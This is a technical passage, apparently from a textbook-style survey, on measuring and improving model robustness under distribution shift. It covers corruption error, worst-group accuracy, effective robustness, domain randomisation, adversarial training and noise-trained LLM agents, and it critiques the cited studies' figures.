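AlexNet gets 88.6% of photographs with Gaussian noise wrong. The plain ResNet-50 gets 71% wrong, so its corruption error is 80, and noise training lowers it to 47. But the plain ResNet-50 is simply a better classifier than AlexNet, and corruption error rewards that as much as it rewards robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clear photographs:

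relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s [E_s,c(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σ_s [E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

Noise raises AlexNet's error by 45.1 points, from a clean error of 43.5%. It raises the plain ResNet-50's error by about 47 points, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 104. On this measure, the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50 looks like no progress. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the same work, concluded that nearly all of the improvement under corruption from AlexNet to ResNet, across the whole line of networks, came from better general accuracy.

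Relative corruption error, like the absolute drop, favors weak models. VGG-11, a later network than AlexNet, averages 123.3 on this measure, so it appears much less robust than AlexNet. Yet its relative corruption error of 122 on Gaussian noise corresponds to an error rate of about 86%, which is lower than AlexNet's 88.6%.

Dividing by AlexNet's results also gives the corruption types weights that nobody chose deliberately. Changing the brightness lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 13 points, while impulse noise lowers it by almost 49, so an extra point lost to brightness counts nearly four times as much in the relative score as one lost to impulse noise. One mild corruption can therefore change the average considerably. SqueezeNet, a very compact network, has a relative mCE of 117.9, and almost half of its excess over 100 comes from JPEG compression alone, on which it scores 229.

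Scores of this kind are comparable only if they use the same reference errors and images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that teams have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and sensibly reports the plain average error alongside the mCE.

### The worst group

Averages can hide a condition in which the system is useless. Worst-group accuracy looks only at that condition:

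A_worst(f) = min over groups g of A_g(f)

A group can be a region, a hospital, a class of patients or a shift type. The satellite-image task in the WILDS collection groups images by region of the world and scores a model by its accuracy in the region where it does worst. This measure is appropriate when good results in Europe don't make up for bad ones in Africa.

Worst-group accuracy, though, depends only on the worst condition. Among the five altered conditions in the earlier table, the ResNet-50's worst was impulse noise at 24% before noise training and altered contrast at 39% afterwards. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by 15 points, but further progress on noise could not raise it any more, and the small loss on fog did not affect it.

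Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low when groups are small. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of ten groups, and the test has 50 items per group. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 71%. The result also depends on the choice of groups, because merging a bad group with a good one hides the bad group's low accuracy.

### Effective and relative robustness

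None of these measures answers the question that Taori and colleagues raised with their invented pair of models, which is whether a model does better under shift than one would expect from its standard accuracy. Their answer is effective robustness:

ρ(f) = A_Q(f) − β(A_P(f))

Here β(x) is the stress accuracy that ordinary models with nominal accuracy x typically reach. To find β, one tests many models that had no special robustness training, converts their accuracies to log-odds and fits a straight line:

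logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) fitted this line to the accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected, using each model's average accuracy over five naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and the second ImageNet test set discussed above. The fitted line had a slope w of 0.76 and an intercept b of −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99.

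For a model with 76% nominal accuracy, the prediction goes as follows.

1. The odds are 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.17, and their logarithm is 1.153.
2. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.876, and adding the intercept gives −0.614.
3. Converting back gives e^(−0.614) / (1 + e^(−0.614)) = 0.351.

An ordinary model that scores 76% on ImageNet should therefore score about 35% on the shifted sets. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy that scores 40% on them has an effective robustness of about 5 points.

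Crabbé and colleagues list accuracies for several networks that share a design but not their training. CLIP is a training method that learns from pictures paired with captions. A CLIP model can sort ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, by checking which class name fits the picture best; this is known as zero-shot use. Here are three versions of one network, ViT-B-32, with the predictions worked out from the line:

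| Training of ViT-B-32 | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | Gap | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels only | 75% | 35% | 40 | 34% | +1 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 60% | 48% | 12 | 23% | +25 |
| CLIP, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76% | 48% | 28 | 35% | +13 |

The network trained on ImageNet alone sits almost exactly on the line, as expected. Fine-tuning CLIP raised its nominal accuracy by 16 points but left its accuracy on the shifted sets unchanged, so both the gap and effective robustness got much worse. Yet on these figures the fine-tuned version is the better choice, because it is no less accurate under shift and far more accurate without it.

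This is why Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, which is just the change in stress accuracy that an intervention brings about:

τ = A_Q(f₁) − A_Q(f₀)

For the fine-tuning, τ is zero. For NoisyAgent's retail result, τ is 36.40 − 31.80 = 4.6 points against GSPO, or 12.3 points against the base model. Most of the 12.3 points come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

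Effective robustness without relative robustness can be useless. In a test on video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness (τ) of −8.5 points. They did better than other networks that were equally poor on standard photographs, but worse than the network one would otherwise have used. Relative robustness is also insufficient alone, because any change that makes a model better all round will make it positive. Taori and colleagues ask for both to be above zero.

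Effective robustness also requires a line fitted to the clean and shifted scores of other models, and most fields don't have one. The ImageNet figures don't apply to retail agents. One can fit a rough line to the four versions of Qwen3-8B that had no noise training (the base model and three kinds of ordinary reinforcement learning). At the noise-trained version's clean score, that line predicts 32% success under noise, while the actual figure was 36.4%. But four versions of one model don't establish a trend, especially when three of them have nearly the same scores.

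### Why accuracies fall on a line

It isn't obvious that β should exist. Two models with the same nominal accuracy could do quite differently under stress, and the classical mathematical bounds allow this: they limit how far the two accuracies can differ but predict no particular relation between them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted stress accuracy against nominal accuracy, after stretching both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the S-shaped curve used earlier for skill and difficulty. (Log-odds have nearly the same effect.)

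Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10's small images, a straight line relating scores on the original test images to scores on a newer collection of the same kind accounted for 99.7% of the variation. The figure was 99.6% for ImageNet and its second test set, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years, where models were scored on their worst region. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or using as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data only moved models along the line.

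A higher score under shifted conditions is weak evidence that a robustness method worked. If ordinary improvements produce the same gain, the method may only have made the model more accurate overall.

Miller and colleagues give a small model in which such a line appears. The label y is +1 or −1, and the inputs for each label form a round normal cloud with centre yμ and spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier has weights θ and answers with the sign of θ·x. Its nominal accuracy is Φ(z), where

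z = θ·μ / (σ|θ|)

Now the conditions change. The centre μ becomes αμ + κΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. The value inside Φ turns into

z′ = (α/γ) · z + κ(θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|)

With d input dimensions, a random direction has almost no overlap with any fixed one, so the last term shrinks like 1/√d. Images have thousands of dimensions, so for them the term is close to zero. This leaves a line with slope α/γ that is the same for every classifier. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a nominal accuracy of 90% becomes 82% under the shift, and 80% becomes 72%.

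The key step is dropping the last term, which requires θ to be independent of Δ. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining on other data can break this independence, because those data may contain information about the shift. Training on shifted conditions is a deliberate attempt to break it, and in this simple model that is how one would expect to get above the line.

### Where the line fails

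Under some shifts, accuracy on the shifted data does not follow a line against nominal accuracy. In Camelyon17, a WILDS task, models identify tumours in tissue images from a hospital that didn't contribute to the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% nominal accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is another exception, with a fit of only 0.44 (1 would be perfect). Their theory suggests that this is because the line depends on the shift preserving the shape of the data cloud, and equal noise in every direction does not preserve it. When they added noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, the fit rose to 0.93.

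Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found downward-sloping lines, where models with higher nominal accuracy have lower accuracy under shift. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in their seed, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, more passes slightly raised nominal accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. A second set of models, trained with an added loss term that pushes them to rely on different features from one another, showed the pattern more clearly. The pattern also appeared in four of five other datasets.

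Across models, accuracy under stress can fall as nominal accuracy rises when a spurious correlation holds under nominal conditions and reverses under stress. Models that rely more on the correlation then do better on the nominal test and worse on the stress test. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the relationship negative.

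Earlier surveys had reported no such trade-offs, which Teney and colleagues attribute to the choice of models. To demonstrate this, they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten starting networks together. The downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical streak like the one an earlier large study had found.

Both camps can be right, since they mostly looked at different shifts and varied different things. But effective robustness depends on the trend line it is measured from. If that line slopes downward, a model that gives up some nominal accuracy for better results under stress is still on trend, so its effective robustness is zero even though it may be the model one wants. A single line also fits badly when the trend bends. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to zero on it, and scores rise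 steeply among more accurate models, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two separate lines. Anyone reporting effective robustness should show the plot, with the ordinary models on it.

### Models with different training data

The CLIP figures above also treat ImageNet as the nominal test for every model, but the zero-shot model never trained on ImageNet, so for that model ImageNet is itself something of a shift. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using the second ImageNet test set as the stress condition. The YFCC models lay on the higher line and looked more robust when ImageNet was the nominal test, but the ImageNet models did when the nominal test was held-out YFCC photographs. Each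 group looked more robust when the nominal test didn't match its training data, because a low nominal score lowers the predicted stress score, which is then easier to beat.

Their remedy is to predict stress accuracy from both nominal tests at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

where x and y are now a model's accuracies on the two tests. The line becomes a plane. They tried this on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet or on mixtures of the two. With CIFAR-10 as the only nominal test, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on a newer CIFAR-like set. With both tests it was 0.6, and the typical error of the prediction fell from 2.2 points to just under 1. The apparent advantage of CLIP models over ImageNet models shrinks in the same way, so the +25 in the table above is best read as a statement about ImageNet-based prediction and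 not about some special quality of CLIP.

A model trained on shifted conditions is in a similar position, because part of its training data isn't nominal. A second test, using new items under the shifts seen in training, would show how much of the model's success under an unseen shift can be predicted from its success under the seen ones. Adding this test requires more models, because fitting a plane takes more points than fitting a line.

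### Weak models that look robust

When there are too few models to fit a line or a plane, comparison with a simple reference model can at least expose weak models. In a typical case from the noise benchmark, DeepSeek-V3-0324's success rate on search tasks went from 21% to 22% when the tools were faulty, while that of GLM-4.6 without its reasoning mode fell from 47% to 39%. DeepSeek-V3-0324 shows no gap, but it fails almost four out of five tasks with or without faulty tools.

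*ControlledShifts*, the 2026 benchmark for predicting the movements of road users, uses two scores. Navarro and colleagues trained four well-known predictors and a naive one that gets only the vehicle's own past path, without a map or information about other traffic. Each score compares a predictor with a reference. For the quality score, the reference is the naive predictor, and for the stability score, it is the same predictor trained and tested on an ordinary random split of the same driving data. All the measures are errors, so they divide the reference's error by the predictor's, and a ratio above 1 means the predictor did better. They combine the ratios for seen and unseen conditions as √(r_seen × r_unseen), then average over five measures and then over three kinds of shift.

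One case shows the arithmetic. When the road layouts changed, the naive predictor's error in the final position went from 8.04 to 7.68 metres, and that of a predictor called Wayformer from 2.72 to 2.93. The naive predictor got better under shift and Wayformer got worse. But the ratios are 2.96 on seen layouts and 2.62 on unseen ones, so Wayformer's combined quality for this measure is 2.78. Averaging the published scores over the three shifts gives:

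| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive predictor, which receives no information about other cars, is the most stable of the five, so ranking by stability alone would put it first.

The scores also have weaknesses. Because quality mixes seen and unseen conditions, a predictor can score well mainly through its performance on familiar roads. Stability compares errors on different sets of scenes, so a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for an effect of the shift. The naive predictor's final error was 10.6 metres on the ordinary split and about 8 metres on both halves of the road-layout split, which suggests that the road-layout scenes were easier for it, and this alone raises its stability. Navarro and colleagues trained each model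 only once per benchmark, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They also admit that choosing the reference is hard. A predictor that assumes constant speed would be easier to understand than a trained one, but it would be so poor that every other predictor would look good by comparison.

### What to report

A report should give at least four raw scores, the nominal and stress performance of both the trained model and its control. Readers can calculate every measure in this section from these scores except the line, the plane and the outside references, though worst-group accuracy requires the scores for each group. The report should then give each model's gap and the gap closure, with their uncertainty. For the retail tasks, a fair summary would be that noise training raised noisy success from 31.8% to 36.4% and clean success from 46.5% to 47.6%, and closed 24% of the control's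 14.7-point gap, with test noise that was mostly of the kinds used in training.

The experimenter should also write down the main measure, the control, the groups and the way of averaging before seeing any results. The retail scores alone give a closure of 0%, 15%, 24% or 26%, depending on the measure and the baseline, and the other task groups give values from 3% to 86%. Somebody who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find one that makes the training look good. The measure should fit the use. An operator who pays for each failure needs the absolute drop, and a hospital that must not fail any one group of patients needs the result for the worst group. A claim that a method adds robustness beyond general accuracy needs effective robustness, the plot that supports it, and a positive relative robustness.

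## Building the training distribution

The simplest way to train on a shift is to apply it to part of the training data. For each batch, the training program takes ordinary examples, alters a share λ of them with corruptions from a fixed list, keeps the labels, and updates the model on the whole batch. It looks for the model weights θ that minimise

(1 − λ) · E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] + λ · E[ℓ(f_θ(c(x)), y)]

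Here f_θ(x) is the model's output for input x, y is the correct label, and c is a corruption drawn from the list. The loss ℓ grows as the output gets worse. E averages over nominal examples and, in the second term, also over corruptions. Rusak and colleagues used λ = 0.5 with Gaussian noise as the only corruption.

Adding a list of corruptions to the training data takes a few lines of code, but Geirhos and colleagues found that a network can memorise those corruptions without becoming robust to others.

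### Mixing random transformations

*AugMix* (2019) presents a method meant to prevent such memorisation by making the alterations very diverse. For each photograph x, the program does the following:

1. It builds several chains of simple operations, such as a small rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colours, and applies each chain to x.
2. It draws random weights w₁, …, w_k that are at least 0 and add up to 1, and averages the k results with these weights.
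3. It blends the average with the original photograph in a random proportion, which gives an altered version x′.
4. It repeats all this to get another version, x″.

A single long chain would also give diverse images, but it can quickly degrade them until their labels no longer fit. Averaging several short chains keeps the object recognisable.

The loss has two parts:

ℓ(p, y) + γ · JS(p, p′, p″)

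Here p, p′ and p″ are the class probabilities that the network gives for x, x′ and x″. The number γ sets how much the second part counts. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. With M as their average,

JS = [KL(p‖M) + KL(p′‖M) + KL(p″‖M)] / 3, where KL(p‖M) = Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / M_j)

and j runs over the classes. If there are two classes and the network gives "dog" 90% on two versions and 30% on the third, JS is 0.19. If all three predictions agree, it is 0. The network therefore learns the right answer from the clear photograph and also learns not to change that answer when the photograph changes.

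### Domain randomisation

In a simulator, the experimenter can vary the world itself. Domain randomisation draws the simulator's parameters ξ, such as friction or camera position, from a chosen distribution p(ξ) and trains on whatever the simulator then produces. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the objective as

min over θ of E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ E_{x ~ p(x|ξ)} ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

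where p(x|ξ) is the distribution of camera images that the simulator produces with parameters ξ, and y is the correct action. In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the loss, and training maximises it.

The simulator doesn't have to match reality exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a policy does in each. A policy that handles the differences can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. The hope behind domain randomisation is that, for the policy, real conditions will be like one more draw from p(ξ).

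### Widening the range automatically

If the range is very wide from the start, the policy may fail so often that it learns little. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, therefore used an algorithm that generates harder environments as training proceeds. A typical rule of this kind keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter and repeats three steps:

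1. Set one parameter to one of its limits and draw the others from their current ranges.
2. Run the policy several times and average its success.
3. Move that limit outwards if the average is above a high threshold, inwards if it is below a low threshold, and otherwise leave it alone.

Suppose friction currently varies between 0.8 and 1.2 times its nominal value. If the policy succeeds often enough at 0.8, the lower limit might move to 0.75. If it then fails most of the time at 0.75, the limit moves back to 0.8.

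Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises keeping some easier cases in the mix and checking that the final range covers the conditions of use. Easier cases quickly become rare as the ranges widen. If the ranges of ten parameters each double, a uniform draw falls inside all ten original ranges only once in 1,024 times. Reserving a fixed share of training for nominal conditions is therefore safer than relying on random draws to include them.

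### Adversarial training

Random changes prepare a model for average conditions. Adversarial training looks for the change that hurts the model most:

min over θ of E[ max over d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Here d is a change to the input, ‖d‖ is its size (often the largest change to any single pixel), and ε is the largest size allowed. The inner maximum has no simple formula for a neural network, so the program approximates it with a loop:

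1. Start with a small random d.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to d, which shows which way to change each pixel to make the loss grow.
3. Move every pixel one small step in that direction, then cut back any change larger than ε.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, update θ on the altered input x + d.

Each update therefore needs about K + 1 gradient calculations instead of one. The resulting robustness is also specific to the changes that ε allows. For example, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 discussed earlier did worse than the plain network on ordinary noise.

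For a language-model agent, there is usually no gradient through a failed tool or a vague user, so the inner loop has to search by trial and error. *AgentNoiseBench* used this kind of search, but only to build its test.

A severe attack can also disrupt training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, study changes to the agent's network instead of its surroundings, such as removing some internal channels to save computing power. They argue that searching for the most harmful change can push an agent into behaviour that earns little reward, where it learns less. Their method uses random noise, which is weaker in the channels where the agent is most sensitive. Adversarial training, by contrast, looks for those weak points.

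### Extra weight on the worst source

With data from several real sources, such as hospitals, nobody needs to invent the shifts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours the largest source. Worst-group training instead solves

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on source g, and the weights q_g are at least 0 and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the source with the highest loss. In practice, that would make training jump back and forth between sources, so the program changes the weights gradually. After each batch, it multiplies q_g by e^(η L_g), where η sets the speed, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. It then updates θ on the weighted loss.

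For example, if two hospitals start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.8, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.62. If the second hospital's loss stays higher, its weight keeps growing.

This method focuses training on the wrong errors when a source has a high loss for reasons that training can't fix, such as careless labels. It would help to subtract from each L_g the lowest loss that a model trained on that source alone can reach, for the same reason that a target-trained model helps separate shift from difficulty. The method also protects only against new mixtures of the sources it has, which don't include a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner.

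### How wide to make the range

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares three widths of domain randomisation for TOCABI, a walking robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The error in the last row is the typical difference between the commanded and actual forward speed.

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
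|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, relative to nominal | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Mass of each body part, relative to nominal | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Motor torque constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0–5 ms | 0–10 ms | 0–15 ms |
| Forward speed error | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The wide range did worse than the reference range, which fits the warning that too much variation makes a policy overcautious. The narrow range did worst, which is more surprising because the test appears to have used nominal conditions. The evidence for this is that the reference policy's error is identical to its error in the paper's nominal test.

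A likely explanation is that the nominal test also involved a shift. Cha and colleagues trained the policies in the Isaac Gym simulator but ran the nominal test in MuJoCo, which calculates movement and contact differently. A policy trained with little variation may have relied on details of Isaac Gym.

The researchers widened all the parameters together, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so the result depends entirely on forward speed. The reference range did best partly because the researchers had already adjusted it for this robot. They tested only three widths, so the most we can conclude is that the best setting for this robot probably lies between narrow and wide.

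Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a bound that shows why an intermediate width can be best. They study a method that minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance r of the training distribution. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Let D be the distance from the training distribution to the actual conditions of use. The excess loss under those conditions is then at most

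L · max(0, D − r) + C(r) + a remainder that doesn't depend on r

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, and C(r) is a penalty that grows with r. (Li and colleagues write the first term as the distance from the conditions of use to the nearest distribution that the method protects against. Mixing the two distributions in the right proportion shows that this distance is D − r when D is larger than r.)

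With r = 0, the model has no protection and the first term is L · D. As r grows, the first term shrinks, reaching zero at r = D. Increasing r further only increases the penalty. This is a bound on the loss, not a prediction of it, and domain randomisation averages over conditions, whereas this method takes the worst case. Still, the humanoid's errors have the same shape as the bound.

D is rarely known. Li and colleagues point out that reliable learning under arbitrary changes is generally impossible without any information about the shift. An engineer should therefore measure what they can, such as the robot's mass and delays, and set the range around the remaining uncertainty. Lee gives the same advice for tasks that need precision, and adds that the combinations of values should be plausible.

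Choosing the width of the training ranges also requires testing the policy outside them. Cha and colleagues tested their conventionally randomised policy on 2,048 simulated robots, and it succeeded 94.1% of the time within the training ranges. Success fell to 89.5% when they extended the test ranges about 10% beyond those. Performance didn't collapse outside the training ranges, but the paper gives two different friction ranges for this test, and one of them lies inside the training range.

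### Which factors to vary

The study by Jin and colleagues is unusually informative here because it varied one factor at a time. They trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on five tabletop tasks. The training took place entirely in simulation, and the tests used a real two-armed robot with changed backgrounds, lighting, objects and positions. Every version trained on 100 demonstrations per task, so varied demonstrations replaced plain ones and did not add to them. These are the real-world success rates, averaged over the five tasks:

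| Factors varied in training | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Clutter on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera and clutter | 28.4% |
| Table height, camera and lighting | 30.8% |
| Table height, camera and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its appearance. Jin and colleagues suggest that varying geometry strengthens the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. Geometry may also matter more for the simpler reason that a real camera and table never stand exactly where the simulated ones do. Every real trial therefore includes a small change in geometry, but only some include a new background.

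The ranking may not hold elsewhere, because it depends on how strongly the researchers varied each factor, and there is no common unit for comparing a camera shift with a change of wallpaper. A factor can look unimportant because its range was too small. The results table also has no version in which only table height and camera position vary, so it doesn't show exactly how much the third factor adds. The safest conclusion is that varying everything worked best for these tasks, and that an engineer with time for only one factor should probably not start with lighting.

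Some differences don't correspond to any parameter the simulator offers. Cha and colleagues show why this limits domain randomisation. Changing the simulator's parameters ξ, such as mass, friction or motor strength, has the same effect on the robot's movement as adding a torque d(s, ξ) at the joints in the nominal simulator, where s is the robot's current state. Training therefore prepares the policy only for functions d that the simulator can produce with some setting of ξ.

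They instead generate d directly. At the start of each training run in the simulator, they draw random weights for a small neural network, which then turns the robot's state into extra torques of up to 50 newton metres. The network is never trained and serves only to produce varied disturbances. In one test, they added springs, which no policy had encountered in training, to the simulated joints. At a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, the conventionally randomised policy did not move the robot forward, while the policy trained with random torques walked at 0.36 m/s, less than half that speed.

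### How often to vary them

The program can draw new conditions once per run or for every camera frame. Jin and colleagues tried both for three of their factors:

| Factor | New draw per run | New draw per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

They kept table height and clutter constant within each run, because changing them halfway would have made some planned movements impossible.

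The gain for camera and background may come from greater variety rather than from the rapid change. With one draw for each of 100 demonstrations, the policy sees at most 100 backgrounds per task, while a draw per frame gives it far more combinations of background and arm position. Training on more demonstrations with one draw each would show which explanation is right.

Frame-by-frame changes also suit this policy because it acts on the current image and has no memory. A policy with memory can work out from the first few seconds that the floor is slippery and adjust. Akkaya and colleagues saw signs of this in their policies with memory. The policy can only adjust this way if the floor stays slippery for a while, so properties that are constant in real use should usually be constant within a training run too.

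### How much clean data to keep

NoisyAgent, Chen and colleagues' method for training language-model agents with vague users and faulty tools, mixes clean and noisy attempts at the same task. The agent makes 64 attempts (rollouts) at each task, and the method adds noise to some of them, but never more than half.

Reinforcement learning of this type compares attempts with one another. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

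A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The update makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Chen and colleagues calculate μ and σ separately for clean and noisy attempts.

A small example shows what this changes. Suppose that three of four clean attempts succeed (reward 1) and one of four noisy attempts does.

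| | All eight together | Clean and noisy separately |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

If clean and noisy attempts share one group, the clean attempts get a positive advantage on average only because they were easier. Grouping them separately makes the average advantage zero for each kind, and the one success under noise then gets three times the advantage of a clean success.

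The full objective adds up both kinds of attempt. Training chooses θ to maximise

J(θ) = E_q [ (1/G) · ( Σ_clean U_i(A_i) + Σ_noisy U_j(A_j) ) ]

U_i(A) = (1/L_i) · Σ_t min( ρ_i,t · A, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here q is a task, G is the number of attempts at it, and L_i is the length of attempt i. The ratio ρ_i,t is the probability of step t of attempt i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function limits this ratio to within ε of 1, so changing the agent too much in a single update doesn't raise the objective further.

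The amount of noise follows a schedule:

1. Start with clean attempts only, then bring in mild noise.
2. For each type of noise, measure Δ, the success rate on clean attempts minus the success rate on noisy attempts at the same tasks.
3. If Δ is below 0.05, make that type of noise both stronger and more frequent, up to the limit of half the attempts.
4. Otherwise, continue at the current level.

Like any robustness gap, Δ can't exceed the clean success rate. On very hard tasks, where an agent succeeds on fewer than 5% of clean attempts, Δ would stay below 0.05 and the noise would increase even though the agent has learned nothing. Also requiring a minimum clean success rate before increasing the noise would prevent this. Δ must also be measured over many tasks to be reliable. With 32 attempts of each kind and success rates near 50%, the standard error of Δ for one task is about 0.125, more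 than twice the 0.05 threshold.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and tested the results on food-delivery tasks with Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No schedule | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise in training | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

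Putting noise in every attempt was the worst of the four training methods. It did worse than training without noise, even on the noisy test, and left almost no benefit from training. Yet its robustness gap was only 1.5 points, compared with 5.25 for training without noise, a gap closure of 71%. Gap closure alone would therefore have made the method look successful.

The schedule seems to matter much less. It adds 1.5 points under noise, which could easily be luck. Scores on these tasks move in steps of 0.25 points, which fits 100 tasks run four times each, so a gain of 1.5 points would be six more successes in 400 runs.

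It is less clear why adding noise to every attempt did so badly. Without clean attempts, the program can't calculate Δ and has no separate groups to normalise, so this version may differ from the full method in several ways at once. Comparing clean shares such as 25%, 50% and 75%, with everything else unchanged, would be more useful for choosing λ. For now, the evidence supports keeping a substantial share of attempts clean, but not any particular percentage.

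### The cost under nominal conditions

Training on shifts can make a model worse under nominal conditions when it can't tell which conditions it is in. Imagine a robot that should push with a force of 10 newtons on a smooth floor and 14 on a rough one, and suppose its loss is the square of its error. If it can't detect the floor, it has to use one force u for both. With a share λ of rough floors in training, it minimises

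(1 − λ)(u − 10)² + λ(u − 14)²

and the best choice is u = 10 + 4λ. With half the training on rough floors, it pushes with 12 newtons and is wrong on both. If it can detect the floor, it can use 10 and 14, and the robustness costs nothing.

This may explain why the reported drops in performance under normal conditions differ so much. Noise is visible in a photograph, so a network can learn to treat grainy pictures differently from clear ones. The noise-trained ResNet-50 lost only 0.2 points on clear pictures. A robot can't directly observe that its motors are weaker than usual. It has to infer this from how its body moves, and if it can't, it has to move in a way that is safe for both weak and strong motors.

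Some evidence suggests that training on shifted conditions can worsen performance. The humanoid had a larger error with wide randomisation, and the delivery agent's score on clean tasks fell from 21.25% to 14.75% when every training attempt was noisy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost about 15 points on clear photographs.

By contrast, NoisyAgent's full method beat ordinary training on clean tasks by between 0.5 and 3 points in all twelve comparisons, which covered six groups of tasks and two model sizes. Chen and colleagues think the noise teaches the agent to recover from mistakes, which helps in clean conditions too. The comparisons within each model size share the same trained agent, so they are closer to two independent results than to twelve.

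Success rates also don't measure running costs, which can matter to an operator who pays by the token (a word or part of a word). On clean retail tasks, the noise-trained agent wrote 3,923 tokens of output per task, compared with 1,982 for the agent with ordinary training. Its hidden reasoning was also slightly longer, and it produced about 24% more text in total. It made slightly fewer tool calls.

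Cha and colleagues also report that their random torques did not reduce nominal performance, but every policy they compare was trained with some randomisation, so they have no unrandomised baseline to test this against. Their nominal results are also inconsistent. At a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, the conventionally randomised policy had a typical forward error of 0.20 m/s in one test, but its speed averaged only 0.42 m/s in another. That average shortfall of 0.38 m/s is incompatible with the smaller error, so the two tests must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

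The loss in performance on clean data depends on the share of clean examples in the training set, the range of conditions it covers, and whether the model can detect those conditions, so each experiment has to measure it.

### The control model

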